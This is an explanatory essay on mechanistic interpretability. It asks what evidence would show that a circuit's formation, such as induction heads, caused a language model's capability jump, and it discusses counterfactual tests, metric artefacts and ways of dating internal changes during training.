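# Evidence needed to show that an internal transition caused a jump in a model's capability

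## What the claim says, and the background it needs

Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, and most of their abilities improve gradually. In a capability jump, a measured ability climbs from almost nothing to most of its final level over a short stretch of training, or between one model size and the next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute their outputs, have often found that something inside the network changed at about the same time, and many have credited the jump to that internal transition. In the most studied case, described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found that a small mechanism in language models, the induction head, appears in the same narrow window of training in which the models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Showing that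 induction heads caused this jump takes more evidence than the shared timing, because something else could have caused both.

### Training, loss and checkpoints

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at every position. For each prediction, it outputs a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these logits into probabilities, and adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies the odds on that token by about 2.7. Loss measures how far a prediction missed. For a single token, it equals −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when *p* is one half, 1.39 when *p* is one quarter, and zero when *p* is 1.

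In each training step, the software runs the model on a batch of text, computes the average loss, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would lower that average. Nobody specifies which mechanisms the weights should implement. During training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which researchers can later test, examine the internals of, or resume training from. A number called the seed determines a run's random choices, such as the starting weights, so runs that differ only in their seed are repeats of one experiment.

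Olsson and colleagues defined an in-context learning score as how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In their models with more than one layer, the score rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. A score of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token, on geometric average, about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Many researchers use "in-context learning" more narrowly, to mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, and that ability need not jump when the score does. A claim about the jump is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, defines emergence relative to a particular sequence of models and a specified observable.

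### How an induction head works

Nearly all language models of this kind are transformers. For each position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the stream as a shared channel whose content at any layer is the original encoding of the tokens plus the outputs of all the components so far.

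The components that write to the stream are attention heads and MLPs. Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query, a key and a value for each position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the matches into weights, and adds the weighted values to the stream at the current position. MLPs transform the numbers at each position separately. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out an identifiable computation.

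The induction circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. Take the text "A B C A B ?", where the natural continuation is C. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies into each position the identity of the token just before it:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Added by the previous-token head | nothing | "after A" | "after B" | "after C" | "after A" |

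In the later layer, the induction head forms its query at position 5 from the current token, B. Its keys come from the bottom row of the table, not from the tokens themselves. Only position 3 carries "after B", so the head attends there, copies the token C to position 5 and raises C's logit. The circuit works for any tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training, so it follows a general rule rather than storing common phrases.

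An ordinary one-layer transformer cannot form an induction head because the task needs two heads working in successive steps. A head computes each match from the contents of two positions, and position 3 contains no information about B until an earlier head writes "after B" there. Needing both heads might also make the ability appear suddenly, since neither can complete the pattern without the other.

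Researchers can observe a mechanism's whole formation in a small enough model, but full-sized language models do not allow such a clear account. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) follows 19 quantities through the training of a small transformer on an in-context learning task. Three of them grow large and together make up an induction head; one, for instance, makes each label attend to the item before it. The loss drops as the three grow. When the experimenters restricted training to those three, the loss dropped in much the same way and slightly sooner, so the drop does not require the other sixteen.

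### The claim as a counterfactual

The exact claim is that this ability would not have jumped at this time if this circuit had not formed at this time. This form comes from a theory of causation that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), one actual event causally depends on another, distinct event if and only if the first would not have occurred without the second. Some of the theory's details matter a good deal for neural networks.

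"Distinct" means that neither event is part of the other or implies it. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by showing a model a repeated string of random tokens and checking whether a head attends to the right place and makes the right token more likely. If the ability in question were copying repeated random strings, "the heads formed" and "the ability rose" would come close to describing the same event, and the causal claim would be nearly empty. If the ability is instead measured by loss on ordinary text, the claim could easily be false, so it is worth testing.

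Lewis also holds the past fixed. The imagined run matches the real one until just before the circuit formed, then differs only in that the circuit fails to form. This rule keeps a common cause from creating a false dependence. If an earlier change in the network led to both the circuit and the jump, the jump would still have followed from that change without the circuit, so it does not depend on the circuit. Suppressing the circuit by halving the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) from the start would tell an experimenter little, because it would disturb the earlier change as well. An experimenter can closely approximate the imagined run by restarting from a checkpoint, feeding in the same data in the same order, and altering one thing, but it is difficult to alter only one thing.

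The timing of a jump also depends on chance, since it may come earlier or later under a different seed. Under Lewis's later version of the theory, it is enough that the effect would have been much less likely without the cause. For training runs, this means that if the circuit is prevented from forming, jumps within the usual window should become rare across many seeds.

Backup causes create more problems for counterfactual tests. In the standard philosophical example, two assassins aim at a dictator. One fires, and the other sees this and holds back. The shot killed the dictator, although he would have died without it because the second assassin would have fired. Similarly, a network that cannot build induction heads might build another circuit for the same job. The ability would then still jump, even though induction heads caused the jump in the ordinary run. Mueller (2024) warns interpretability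 researchers in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that counterfactual tests miss causes when several are each sufficient for the effect. Specifying when the jump happened helps somewhat. If the replacement circuit takes longer to form, the jump comes later, so it is still true that the ability would not have jumped when it did without induction heads.

The claim combines several assertions, each of which can be false while the others are true: the ability jumped, the network's internals changed in a way that a researcher can identify, and the internal change caused the jump. Many accounts add that the internal change was itself abrupt. People tend to infer this from the behaviour, but the counterfactual does not require it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives a reason not to infer it: a program that works only when complete improves suddenly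 when its last piece is added, no matter how quickly or slowly the earlier pieces came together. Barez and colleagues also caution that internal and behavioural transitions need not coincide or be equally sharp. If the circuit grew slowly, "formed at this time" needs a definition, such as the point at which the circuit began to dominate the output.

### Why a working circuit is not enough

Much of the evidence about circuits supports the implementation claim, that a circuit produces the behaviour in a given checkpoint. This is weaker than the counterfactual transition claim, that the circuit's formation produced the jump when it happened.

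The tests for whether a circuit implements a behaviour are fairly standard. Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the model receives activations from a corrupted input. Few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient, and according to the survey, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour. Even if a circuit passed these tests perfectly, that would not settle whether an internal transition caused the jump in capability.

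A little notation shows why. Let *A*(θ) be the measured ability of a network with weights θ, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be checkpoints just before and just after the jump, so that the jump is *A*(θ₂) − *A*(θ₁). Two comparisons are then possible:

- Implementation: *A*(θ₂) against *A*(θ₂ without the circuit). The experimenter takes the later checkpoint and cuts the circuit out.
- Transition: *A*(θ₂) against *A*(θ₂*), where θ₂* is the checkpoint that the same run would have reached had the circuit never formed.

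Cutthe circuit out of θ₂, and what remains is a network that trained alongside the circuit and may rely on it. In θ₂*, the rest of the network trained without the circuit and could have learned another way to do the task. The two comparisons can therefore give different results. Suppose an in-context learning score rises from 0.15 to 0.40 nats. Cutting the circuit out of the later checkpoint lowers the score to 0.05, a drop larger than the whole jump, but a run in which the circuit never forms still reaches 0.30. The circuit then implements most of the ability at θ₂, but its formation accounts for only 0.10 of the 0.25 nats gained, or 40 per cent of the jump.

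Barez and colleagues point out that removing an induction head from the final model shows that the model needs it at that checkpoint, but not that the circuit's formation caused the capability to develop. Olsson and colleagues had evidence on that second question only after they changed the architecture to alter when the circuit could form.

A model can depend on a component whose formation did not cause the jump. Removing the table that turns tokens into numbers destroys in-context learning, but if that table had settled long before the jump, its formation does not explain the timing. The component can also have formed after the jump. Barez and colleagues report work in which different components take over an algorithm while the algorithm itself persists, and work in which induction heads turn into function vector heads, which come to dominate learning from examples in the prompt. Researchers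 who relied on removing heads from the final checkpoint would credit the later heads with a jump that happened before they existed. A circuit can also produce the jump and later be replaced, so that the final model no longer depends on it. Olsson and colleagues consider their own case stronger for the moment of the jump than for the end of training, because much could change inside the model while the score stays flat.

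Showing that training formed a circuit and that the circuit drives an ability is not enough to show that the circuit's formation caused the jump in that ability. Mueller points out that counterfactual dependence in neural networks is generally not transitive, so C may not depend on A even if B depends on A and C depends on B. His concern is with tracing causes through a network's components, but the same caution applies to training.

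### What "mechanistically accurate" demands

Olsson and colleagues call their window a "phase change" and tentatively compare it to ice melting. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) draws the same analogy with physics for abilities that appear as models grow. The analogy is a fair description, since something changed quickly and in kind, but it explains little. Physicists can explain melting as molecules leaving a lattice, and can name the one quantity, temperature, that an experimenter raises to cause it.

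Krakauer and colleagues describe three ways in which language models differ from physical systems that undergo phase transitions. Language models may have no clear phases. The horizontal axis of a scaling plot represents a huge body of interdependent text, a huge number of interdependent weights, or both, rather than a single adjustable quantity. And a trained network takes much of its structure from its data, whereas order in a crystal arises from simple, near-identical parts. They conclude that outward behaviour alone cannot show that such a system has entered a new phase, so researchers must also examine its internals.

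Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that an explanation of a model's internals must concern the model itself and not the product around it, refer to real entities in the network, trace the causal process step by step without gaps, and be open to refutation. The requirement to refer to real entities may rule out one well-known theory of grokking, the phenomenon in which a network that has memorised its training examples begins to generalise only much later. The theory appeals to the relative "efficiency" of two competing circuits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that this explanation is non-ontic, meaning that its terms may not correspond to anything real in the network, because efficiency is a hypothesised metric.

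They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well. Matching outputs may not identify the mechanism. For example, given "A B C A B ?", a model that always predicts the token it has gone longest without seeing would answer C, as an induction head does. Given "A B C B ?", the induction head still answers C, but the other rule gives A. A researcher who tested only the first string could therefore choose the wrong mechanism even though it predicted the output correctly.

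For a transition, the no-gaps requirement means that the causal chain must start in training. In the induction-head example, training updates strengthened the previous-token head and the induction head; the induction head began to use the previous-token head's output; attention at repeated tokens shifted to the correct earlier position; the logits of the correct tokens rose; and loss late in the text fell by the amount of the jump. Each link can be measured at successive checkpoints. The claim is wrong if the ability still jumps at the usual point in training when the circuit cannot form and no substitute appears.

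Few cases have met even part of this standard. Following Krakauer and colleagues, Berti and colleagues ask three questions about any supposedly emergent ability: whether a simple circuit tracks it, whether intervening on the circuit changes it, and whether the circuit screens off the weights, meaning that someone who knew the circuit's state could predict the behaviour without further detail about the weights. Berti and colleagues find that most of the 137 abilities Jason Wei and colleagues catalogued in 2022 have still not been tested on these questions.

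### Jumps between model sizes

In that catalogue, "emergent" refers to changes with model size, not training time. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolation from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Krakauer and colleagues cite three-digit addition in language models of the early 2020s, where accuracy was 1 per cent with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent with 13 billion, and 80 per cent with 175 billion.

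For causal purposes, such figures show a different kind of event from a jump in a training curve. Within one training run, the checkpoints before and after the jump belong to the same network, with the same layers and heads and a shared history up to the earlier checkpoint. Engineers trained the models with 13 and 175 billion parameters separately, from different starting weights and with different numbers of components, so the smaller model is not an earlier state of the larger one. No circuit "formed" between them, and Lewis's rule about holding the past fixed does not apply because they have no shared training history.

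A causal claim about model sizes is still possible, but it has to be a different claim. It must be that the larger model formed a circuit during its own training, that the smaller one did not, and that without the circuit the larger model would have scored about as badly as the smaller one. One-layer and two-layer transformers fit this pattern, and the reason the smaller model falls short is known. Usually the reason is unclear. The smaller model might lack room for the circuit, might have stopped training before the circuit formed, or might have a version too weak to affect the score noticeably. Results from three model sizes cannot distinguish these explanations, but the training histories of the individual models might.

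### The rival explanations

A curve of ability and a curve of circuit strength can rise together for reasons other than the one in the claim:

- The metric has a threshold, as when a test gives no credit for nearly correct answers, so that a steady improvement in the model shows up as a jump.
- A common cause produced both the circuit and the jump; the network may, for example, have just become able to combine heads in different layers, which would help induction heads and other mechanisms at once.
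- The internal change followed the jump, so that the circuit refined or took over an ability that the network already had.
- The circuit was only part of the cause, and other changes in the same window supplied the rest of the gain.
- The circuit grew gradually and its effect showed late, in which case it may well have caused the jump, but there was no abrupt internal event to match the abrupt behaviour.

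More than one of these can be true at once. For example, a circuit could form slowly and account for half of a real improvement, while the scoring rule makes that improvement look sudden.

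## Ruling out a jump made by the metric

Any causal account of a capability jump assumes that the ability itself jumped. Researchers see only a score, and the rule that converts a model's outputs into that score can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Checking for this usually requires no new training, only rescoring saved checkpoints.

### The argument of 2023

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) catalogued the jumps between model sizes that started the dispute. On a set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models improved sharply at 68 billion parameters. On six of the tasks, Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answer, which improved even among small models whose scores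 had not moved. They warned that exact-match scoring of long answers could hide an accumulation of small gains. But they thought this was an incomplete explanation at best, because scores on classification tasks jumped too.

A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion into a calculation. Suppose an answer is *L* tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Exact match gives credit only when all *L* tokens are right, which happens with probability *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*^*L*. A gentler score, token edit distance, counts the changes needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the only errors are wrong tokens, its expected value is *L*(1 − *p*), a straight line in *p*. For a ten-token answer:

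| *p* per token | Loss per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

For a ten-token answer, raising per-token accuracy *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five expected errors and raises exact match by 11 points, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.98 removes fewer than two errors and raises exact match by 71 points. The slope of the curve is *L* × *p*^(*L*−1), where *L* is the answer length in tokens, so one extra percentage point of per-token accuracy adds about 0.02 points of exact match at *p* = 0.5 and about 8 points at *p* = 0.98. If loss falls smoothly as models grow, exact match stays near zero for a long time and then climbs, later for longer answers.

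Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the independence assumption is false. This matters less than it seems, since *p* can stand for the chance of getting a token right when all the earlier ones are right. Variation between questions is a bigger problem. If *p* is 1 on half the questions and 0.6 on the other half, the average is 0.8, but exact match on ten-token answers is about 0.50, not the 0.11 expected if *p* were 0.8 on every question.

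They tested this on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance on the longer answers jumped when they scored the outputs by accuracy, but improved steadily when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two metrics, exact string match or whether the model's top choice was the right option. They could also produce jumps deliberately. The error of a family of image-reconstruction networks fell smoothly with size, but the networks seemed to acquire an ability suddenly when they were scored by the share of images they reconstructed to within a fixed error.

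These results show that a metric can create a jump and that metrics probably created some famous ones, though Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that they created all of them. Berti and colleagues object that token edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. They also point to tasks, such as translation from French, where scores jump even under metrics that give partial credit. Partial credit does not guarantee a smooth score, however, which weakens this second objection. The usual translation metric, BLEU, multiplies together the rates at which one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences match a reference, and gives zero if no four-word sequence matches. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, small changes in the per-token error rate changed BLEU sharply.

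### Small tests, sparse checkpoints and stretched axes

A test with *n* questions cannot register any accuracy between zero and 1/*n*. A model whose true exact-match rate is 0.001 has about a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, and an experimenter would need about 10,000 questions to expect ten correct answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, every GPT-3 model scored above chance. Searching widely for jumps makes the problem worse. BIG-Bench offers at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, and some of the tens of thousands of combinations will show a step by luck.

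Widely spaced checkpoints have a similar effect. The rise in Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score took about 2.5 billion tokens. If they had saved a checkpoint only every 40 billion tokens, they would have seen a low score at one checkpoint and a high score at the next, and they could not have distinguished this rise from a gradual one over the whole interval. Comparisons between model sizes are usually sparser still. In the arithmetic test, for example, the largest GPT-3 model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

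The choice of axes can also create or hide an apparent jump. Suppose accuracy grows in proportion to training, reaching 1 per cent after 1,000 steps, 10 per cent after 10,000 and 100 per cent after 100,000. This is a straight line on linear axes, but on a logarithmic training axis that starts at 100 steps, it stays almost flat for two thirds of the width and then rises steeply. A logarithmic accuracy axis can instead flatten a real jump, and Berti and colleagues also criticise the GPT-3 analysis for this. On some of the arithmetic tasks, accuracy went from below 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent between the last two model sizes, which looks like another even step on a logarithmic axis.

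### Multiple choice and the wrong options

A multiple-choice question is scored 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the right option has a probability of 0.05 and the strongest wrong one 0.10. Training raises them to 0.15 and 0.16. The right option's probability has tripled, but the score is still 0. If the right option then rises to 0.17 while the wrong one stays at 0.16, the score becomes 1. If the right option overtakes the strongest wrong one on many questions at about the same time, the benchmark score jumps.

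The crossing depends on the wrong option as much as on the right one. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tracked individual questions from twelve benchmarks across five model families. On the science benchmark ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer correlated above 0.75 with training compute for roughly 90 per cent of questions. That share fell to 40 per cent when they divided the right answer's probability by the total for the listed options, and it fell further when they measured accuracy. Using the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, did not restore the correlation. A continuous score can therefore still be erratic if it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

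### Probability is not a neutral scale

Replacing accuracy with the probability of the right answer removes the cut-off, but probability is still a nonlinear function of the logits. When a model chooses between two tokens, the probability of the right one is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where the logit difference *d* is the right token's logit minus the other's.

| Logit difference *d* | −4 | −2 | 0 | +2 | +4 |
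|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right token | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Loss (nats) | 4.02 | 2.13 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

If *d* rises at a constant rate from −4 to +4, the probability follows an S-curve, and nearly 80 per cent of its rise comes in the middle half of the period. This happens because the probability is passing through even odds, not because anything special happened to the model.

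Loss is safer in one respect, because a steady change in the logits can make its fall appear to end suddenly but not to start suddenly. Each small increase in *d* lowers the loss by 1 − *p* times that increase, and 1 − *p* shrinks as the model improves. If the logits change steadily, loss therefore falls fastest at the beginning and levels off later, however many rival tokens there are. So if the loss on an example, plotted on a linear training axis, stays flat for a long time and then drops, the logits must have begun to change faster.

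The in-context learning score is built from losses, so the exact-match argument does not apply to it. But the score is a difference between two losses, so its curve can have a different shape from either loss curve. The score would start to rise if the loss at the 500th token began falling faster, but also if that loss kept falling as before while the loss at the 50th token stopped improving. Plotting the two losses separately shows which of these happened.

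Logit difference is often the most useful scale for work on circuits. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their contributions to the logits also add up, apart from a final rescaling. An experimenter can therefore compare a circuit's contribution with the size of the jump.

### How to re-score a jump

The check uses the same checkpoints and the same test questions throughout, so that only the scoring changes.

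1. Save enough checkpoints for several to fall inside the jump. If the original run saved too few, restart it from the last checkpoint before the jump and save more.
2. At each checkpoint, give the model the question plus the correct answer up to each token, and record the logits for the next token. An early slip then cannot spoil the measurement of later tokens.
3. For every example, compute the log-probability of the right token, its logit difference from the best wrong token, and its rank among all the tokens in the vocabulary.
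4. For answers of several tokens, also record the highest loss on any one token. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) uses this as a continuous counterpart to exact match, and finds that results from different seeds still fall into separate clusters under it.
5. Calculate what the original metric should have shown. For exact match, multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens together on each question, then average over questions. If log-probability rose steadily and this calculation reproduces the jump, the metric explains its shape.
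6. Plot single examples before averaging anything.

Rank can show progress well before accuracy improves, as it does for induction. The correct token can rise from 5,000th place to second while accuracy stays at zero. Rank is also unaffected by changes in overall confidence, since doubling every logit changes the log-probabilities but not the order of the tokens. But where thousands of tokens have nearly equal logits, a tiny change can move a token hundreds of places, so an abrupt change in rank alone is weak evidence. The change is hard to attribute to the metric if it also appears in log-probability and logit difference, on the same examples and at the same checkpoints.

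### Jumps that survive

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known surviving case in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints on twelve tasks. They plotted performance against pre-training loss, the average loss on the training text, rather than against model size or training time. For each task, points from all three models fell on a single curve. Performance improved from the outset on eight tasks, but on the other four it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then began to climb. Those four were the examination benchmarks MMLU (in English) and C-Eval (in Chinese), and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K in both languages.

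Du and colleagues re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct choice and with the Brier score, and the turning point remained. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but they explain that this was not progress on the task, because a model can improve its score without learning anything about the questions. On four-option questions with the right answers spread evenly, a model that always puts all its probability on option A gets a Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better), while one that gives each option 0.25 gets 0.75. Only improvement below 0.75 therefore counts as progress. The same reasoning weakens one of the 2023 results, in which LaMDA's jumps on several tasks disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues estimate that only the largest LaMDA model beat random guessing on those tasks, so the smooth improvement among the smaller models may not have been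 progress on the tasks.

The finding has limits. Du and colleagues report continuous re-scoring only for the two examination benchmarks, so the GSM8K result still depends on exact match, and *p*^*L* could account for much of it. Their curves bend at the threshold and then climb gradually, which is a real change in trend but not a jump. They saved checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens, too far apart to show when an internal event happened. The threshold value of 2.2 is specific to their tokenizer and training text, so it doesn't apply to other models.

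A loss threshold also does not show what happened inside the network. Pre-training loss averages over everything the model has learned, so any one value reflects many internal changes. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found similar thresholds in much smaller models, which had to recall a sequence from earlier in their input and continue predicting it. The models began to get the second prediction after the cue right at a loss slightly above 0.1, and the first only at about 0.065, largely regardless of model size. This difference between two closely related abilities is consistent with separate mechanisms but does not identify either. Berti and colleagues also cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models with matching perplexity (a measure of average loss) differed dramatically on downstream tasks after a shift in the data. In that case at least, something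 other than average loss determined the ability.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) gives cleaner evidence that sharp changes can occur without a sharp metric. The experimenters invented people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed their biographies into web text. They trained models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Knowledge of the biographies appeared abruptly as models grew, and again as the share of biographies in the mixture rose. Below the critical share, longer training barely helped. Berti and colleagues report that both transitions persist in validation loss, the loss on text held out from training. Because the facts are random, a model cannot guess them from general knowledge. But these are comparisons between separately trained models, so they do not show whether any single network changed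 abruptly during training.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) follows a single network through training. Hong and Hong trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They tracked the average word length in its output, its correct and incorrect words, the variety of its vocabulary, and statistics comparing its word counts with a standard random distribution. These measures shifted together as the output went from fragments to real words, and the shift was visible on a linear training axis. The loss curves showed nothing unusual. Hong and Hong take the agreement between continuous measures as evidence of a genuine reorganisation.

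That inference is doubtful. A word counts as correct only if every letter is correct, so for a model that writes letter by letter, this measure is equivalent to exact match. A five-letter word comes out right about 3 per cent of the time when *p* is 0.5 and 59 per cent of the time when *p* is 0.9. The other measures come from the same generated text and depend on the same spelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Since the loss curve is smooth, a threshold in the measures could still explain the jump. The per-letter log-probabilities on words the model had just begun to spell correctly would help to test this explanation.

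### When a smooth average hides sharp changes

However, a smooth loss curve does not rule out abrupt changes. If there are 100 kinds of example, and the loss on each drops by 3 nats within 1,000 steps, one kind after another over 100,000 steps, the average loss falls steadily by 0.03 nats every 1,000 steps.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) proposes that language models acquire discrete skills that each help predict some tokens. The researchers plotted loss on individual tokens against model size. Loss on most tokens fell at several sizes, as expected if predicting them draws on several skills. They call these tokens polygenic. On some other tokens, which they call monogenic, loss dropped at a single size. They caution that these single drops could be noise, since the average loss over repeated runs at each size might decline smoothly.

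Pooling models causes the same loss of detail. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang analyzed several thousand models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition with size on any of twelve benchmarks. Model families that jump at different sizes would produce a smooth curve when combined, so this result describes the population and is weak evidence about any one family.

Separating examples may not be enough, because one example can depend on two skills learned at different times. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore divide the loss on each example by direction as well. A training step moves the weights through a space with one dimension per weight, and any such movement is a sum of movements along chosen directions. For an example *x* and a direction *b*, the loss change due to that direction is approximately

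(slope of the loss on *x* along *b*) × (distance the weights moved along *b*),

plus a correction for curvature. Kangaslahti and colleagues choose directions in which the loss surface curves most at successive checkpoints, discard those along which loss did not fall overall, add up the changes over training, and group examples whose curves have similar shapes. They define a hidden breakthrough as one that begins, on average over a group, after the overall loss curve has gone flat.

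In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves recovered the position of the digit being predicted. Grouping by the divided curves also recovered carrying, a skill hidden in the ordinary curves. The method found interpretable groups in English text as well. It dates a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most. Even a gentle or noisy curve has such a point, so the date alone does not show that the change was sharp. Groups of examples that improve together are also only evidence about behaviour, though a researcher can use them to decide where to look for a mechanism, and perhaps which directions in the weights to examine.

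### A threshold does not exclude a mechanism

Suppose a circuit forms gradually between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.98 on ten-token answers. Exact match rises from 0.001 to 0.82, mostly near the end. Re-scoring would show that the metric made the curve look abrupt and that the network did not change suddenly. But the circuit still caused the gain, because if it had not formed, and nothing had replaced it, *p* would have stayed at 0.5 and exact match at 0.001. Dismissing the case as a metric artefact would mean rejecting a correct explanation of the gain.

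If a jump remains under every re-scoring, the logits moved faster at that point in training. This doesn't support the circuit a researcher has in mind more than any other internal explanation.

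## Showing that the internal change and the jump coincide

If a circuit's formation produced a jump, the circuit should form before the ability rises or as it rises. To check this, researchers score both the circuit and the ability at every checkpoint and use the scores to estimate when each one emerged. A clear mismatch in timing can refute the causal claim, but a match supports it only weakly, because much else in the network changes at the same time.

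### Scoring the circuit

The usual detector for induction heads is the prefix-matching score. An experimenter generates *n* random tokens, commonly 50, and feeds the model the same sequence twice in a row. At each position in the second copy, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the current token's first appearance, which lies *n* − 1 positions back. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, define a head's score as its average attention to that target:

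score = (1/*n*) × the sum of α(*i*, *i* − (*n* − 1)) for *i* from *n* + 1 to 2*n*

Here α(*i*, *j*) is the share of attention that the head at position *i* gives to position *j*. In "K Q Z K Q Z", where *n* is 3, the head at position 4 should attend to position 2, because Q followed the first K. A perfect induction head scores 1. With *n* = 50, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all positions so far scores about 0.014.

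The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends, which is half of Olsson and colleagues' test for an induction head. Some heads attend to the right token without making it more likely. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports that two of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in an ordinary model suppressed the correct token, as did six of the top ten in a variant with fewer and weaker induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) likewise found that a probe of attention alone was worse than a probe of the whole head at identifying the training examples that promote induction. Prefix matching therefore dates only the attention pattern, and copying needs to be measured separately over training.

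### Dating each event

A rising curve has no single natural date. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, uses the first checkpoint at which a head's score crosses a threshold. Aoyama and colleagues fit a chain of straight lines to the curve and take the first knot, where one line meets the next. Olsson and colleagues chose their window from the derivative of the in-context learning score, which peaks where the score climbs fastest. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, look for the greatest acceleration, meaning the step *t* that maximises

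[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)],

or the rise over the next Δ steps minus the rise over the previous Δ steps.

These rules disagree even on a perfectly smooth curve. Suppose a head's score follows an S-curve from 0 to 1, is steepest at 3 billion tokens, and takes 1.1 billion tokens to go from 0.1 to 0.9:

| Rule | Date (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|
| First knot of a flat, rising, flat fit | 2.35 |
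| First crossing of 0.1 | 2.45 |
| Greatest acceleration | 2.67 |
| Steepest slope, or first crossing of 0.5 | 3.00 |
| First crossing of 0.9 | 3.55 |

If a researcher dated the circuit by the first knot in its curve and the ability by when its curve crossed 0.9, the circuit would seem to come 1.2 billion tokens earlier even if the two curves were identical. Researchers need to date both curves by the same rule, and a claim about which came first should hold under several thresholds.

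A threshold in the ability metric can still make the ability appear to lag behind the internal change. In a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters, Aoyama and colleagues found that accuracy at completing repeated random strings rose slightly later than the heads' prefix-matching score. The average rank of the correct token improved along with the prefix-matching score, so the delay in accuracy reflects the scoring method more than a lag in the network.

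The date of the internal change also depends on which quantity the researcher tracks. Xu tracked the participation ratio, roughly the number of independent directions in which a head's output varies between inputs. For one induction head in Pythia 1B, an open model with many public checkpoints, this ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion training tokens. The head's attention passed the threshold for induction later, between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens. Xu describes this as a twelvefold lead, but the checkpoints are far enough apart that it could be only twofold. The ratio also rises in heads that go on to do other jobs, so researchers can't use its rise to date induction specifically.

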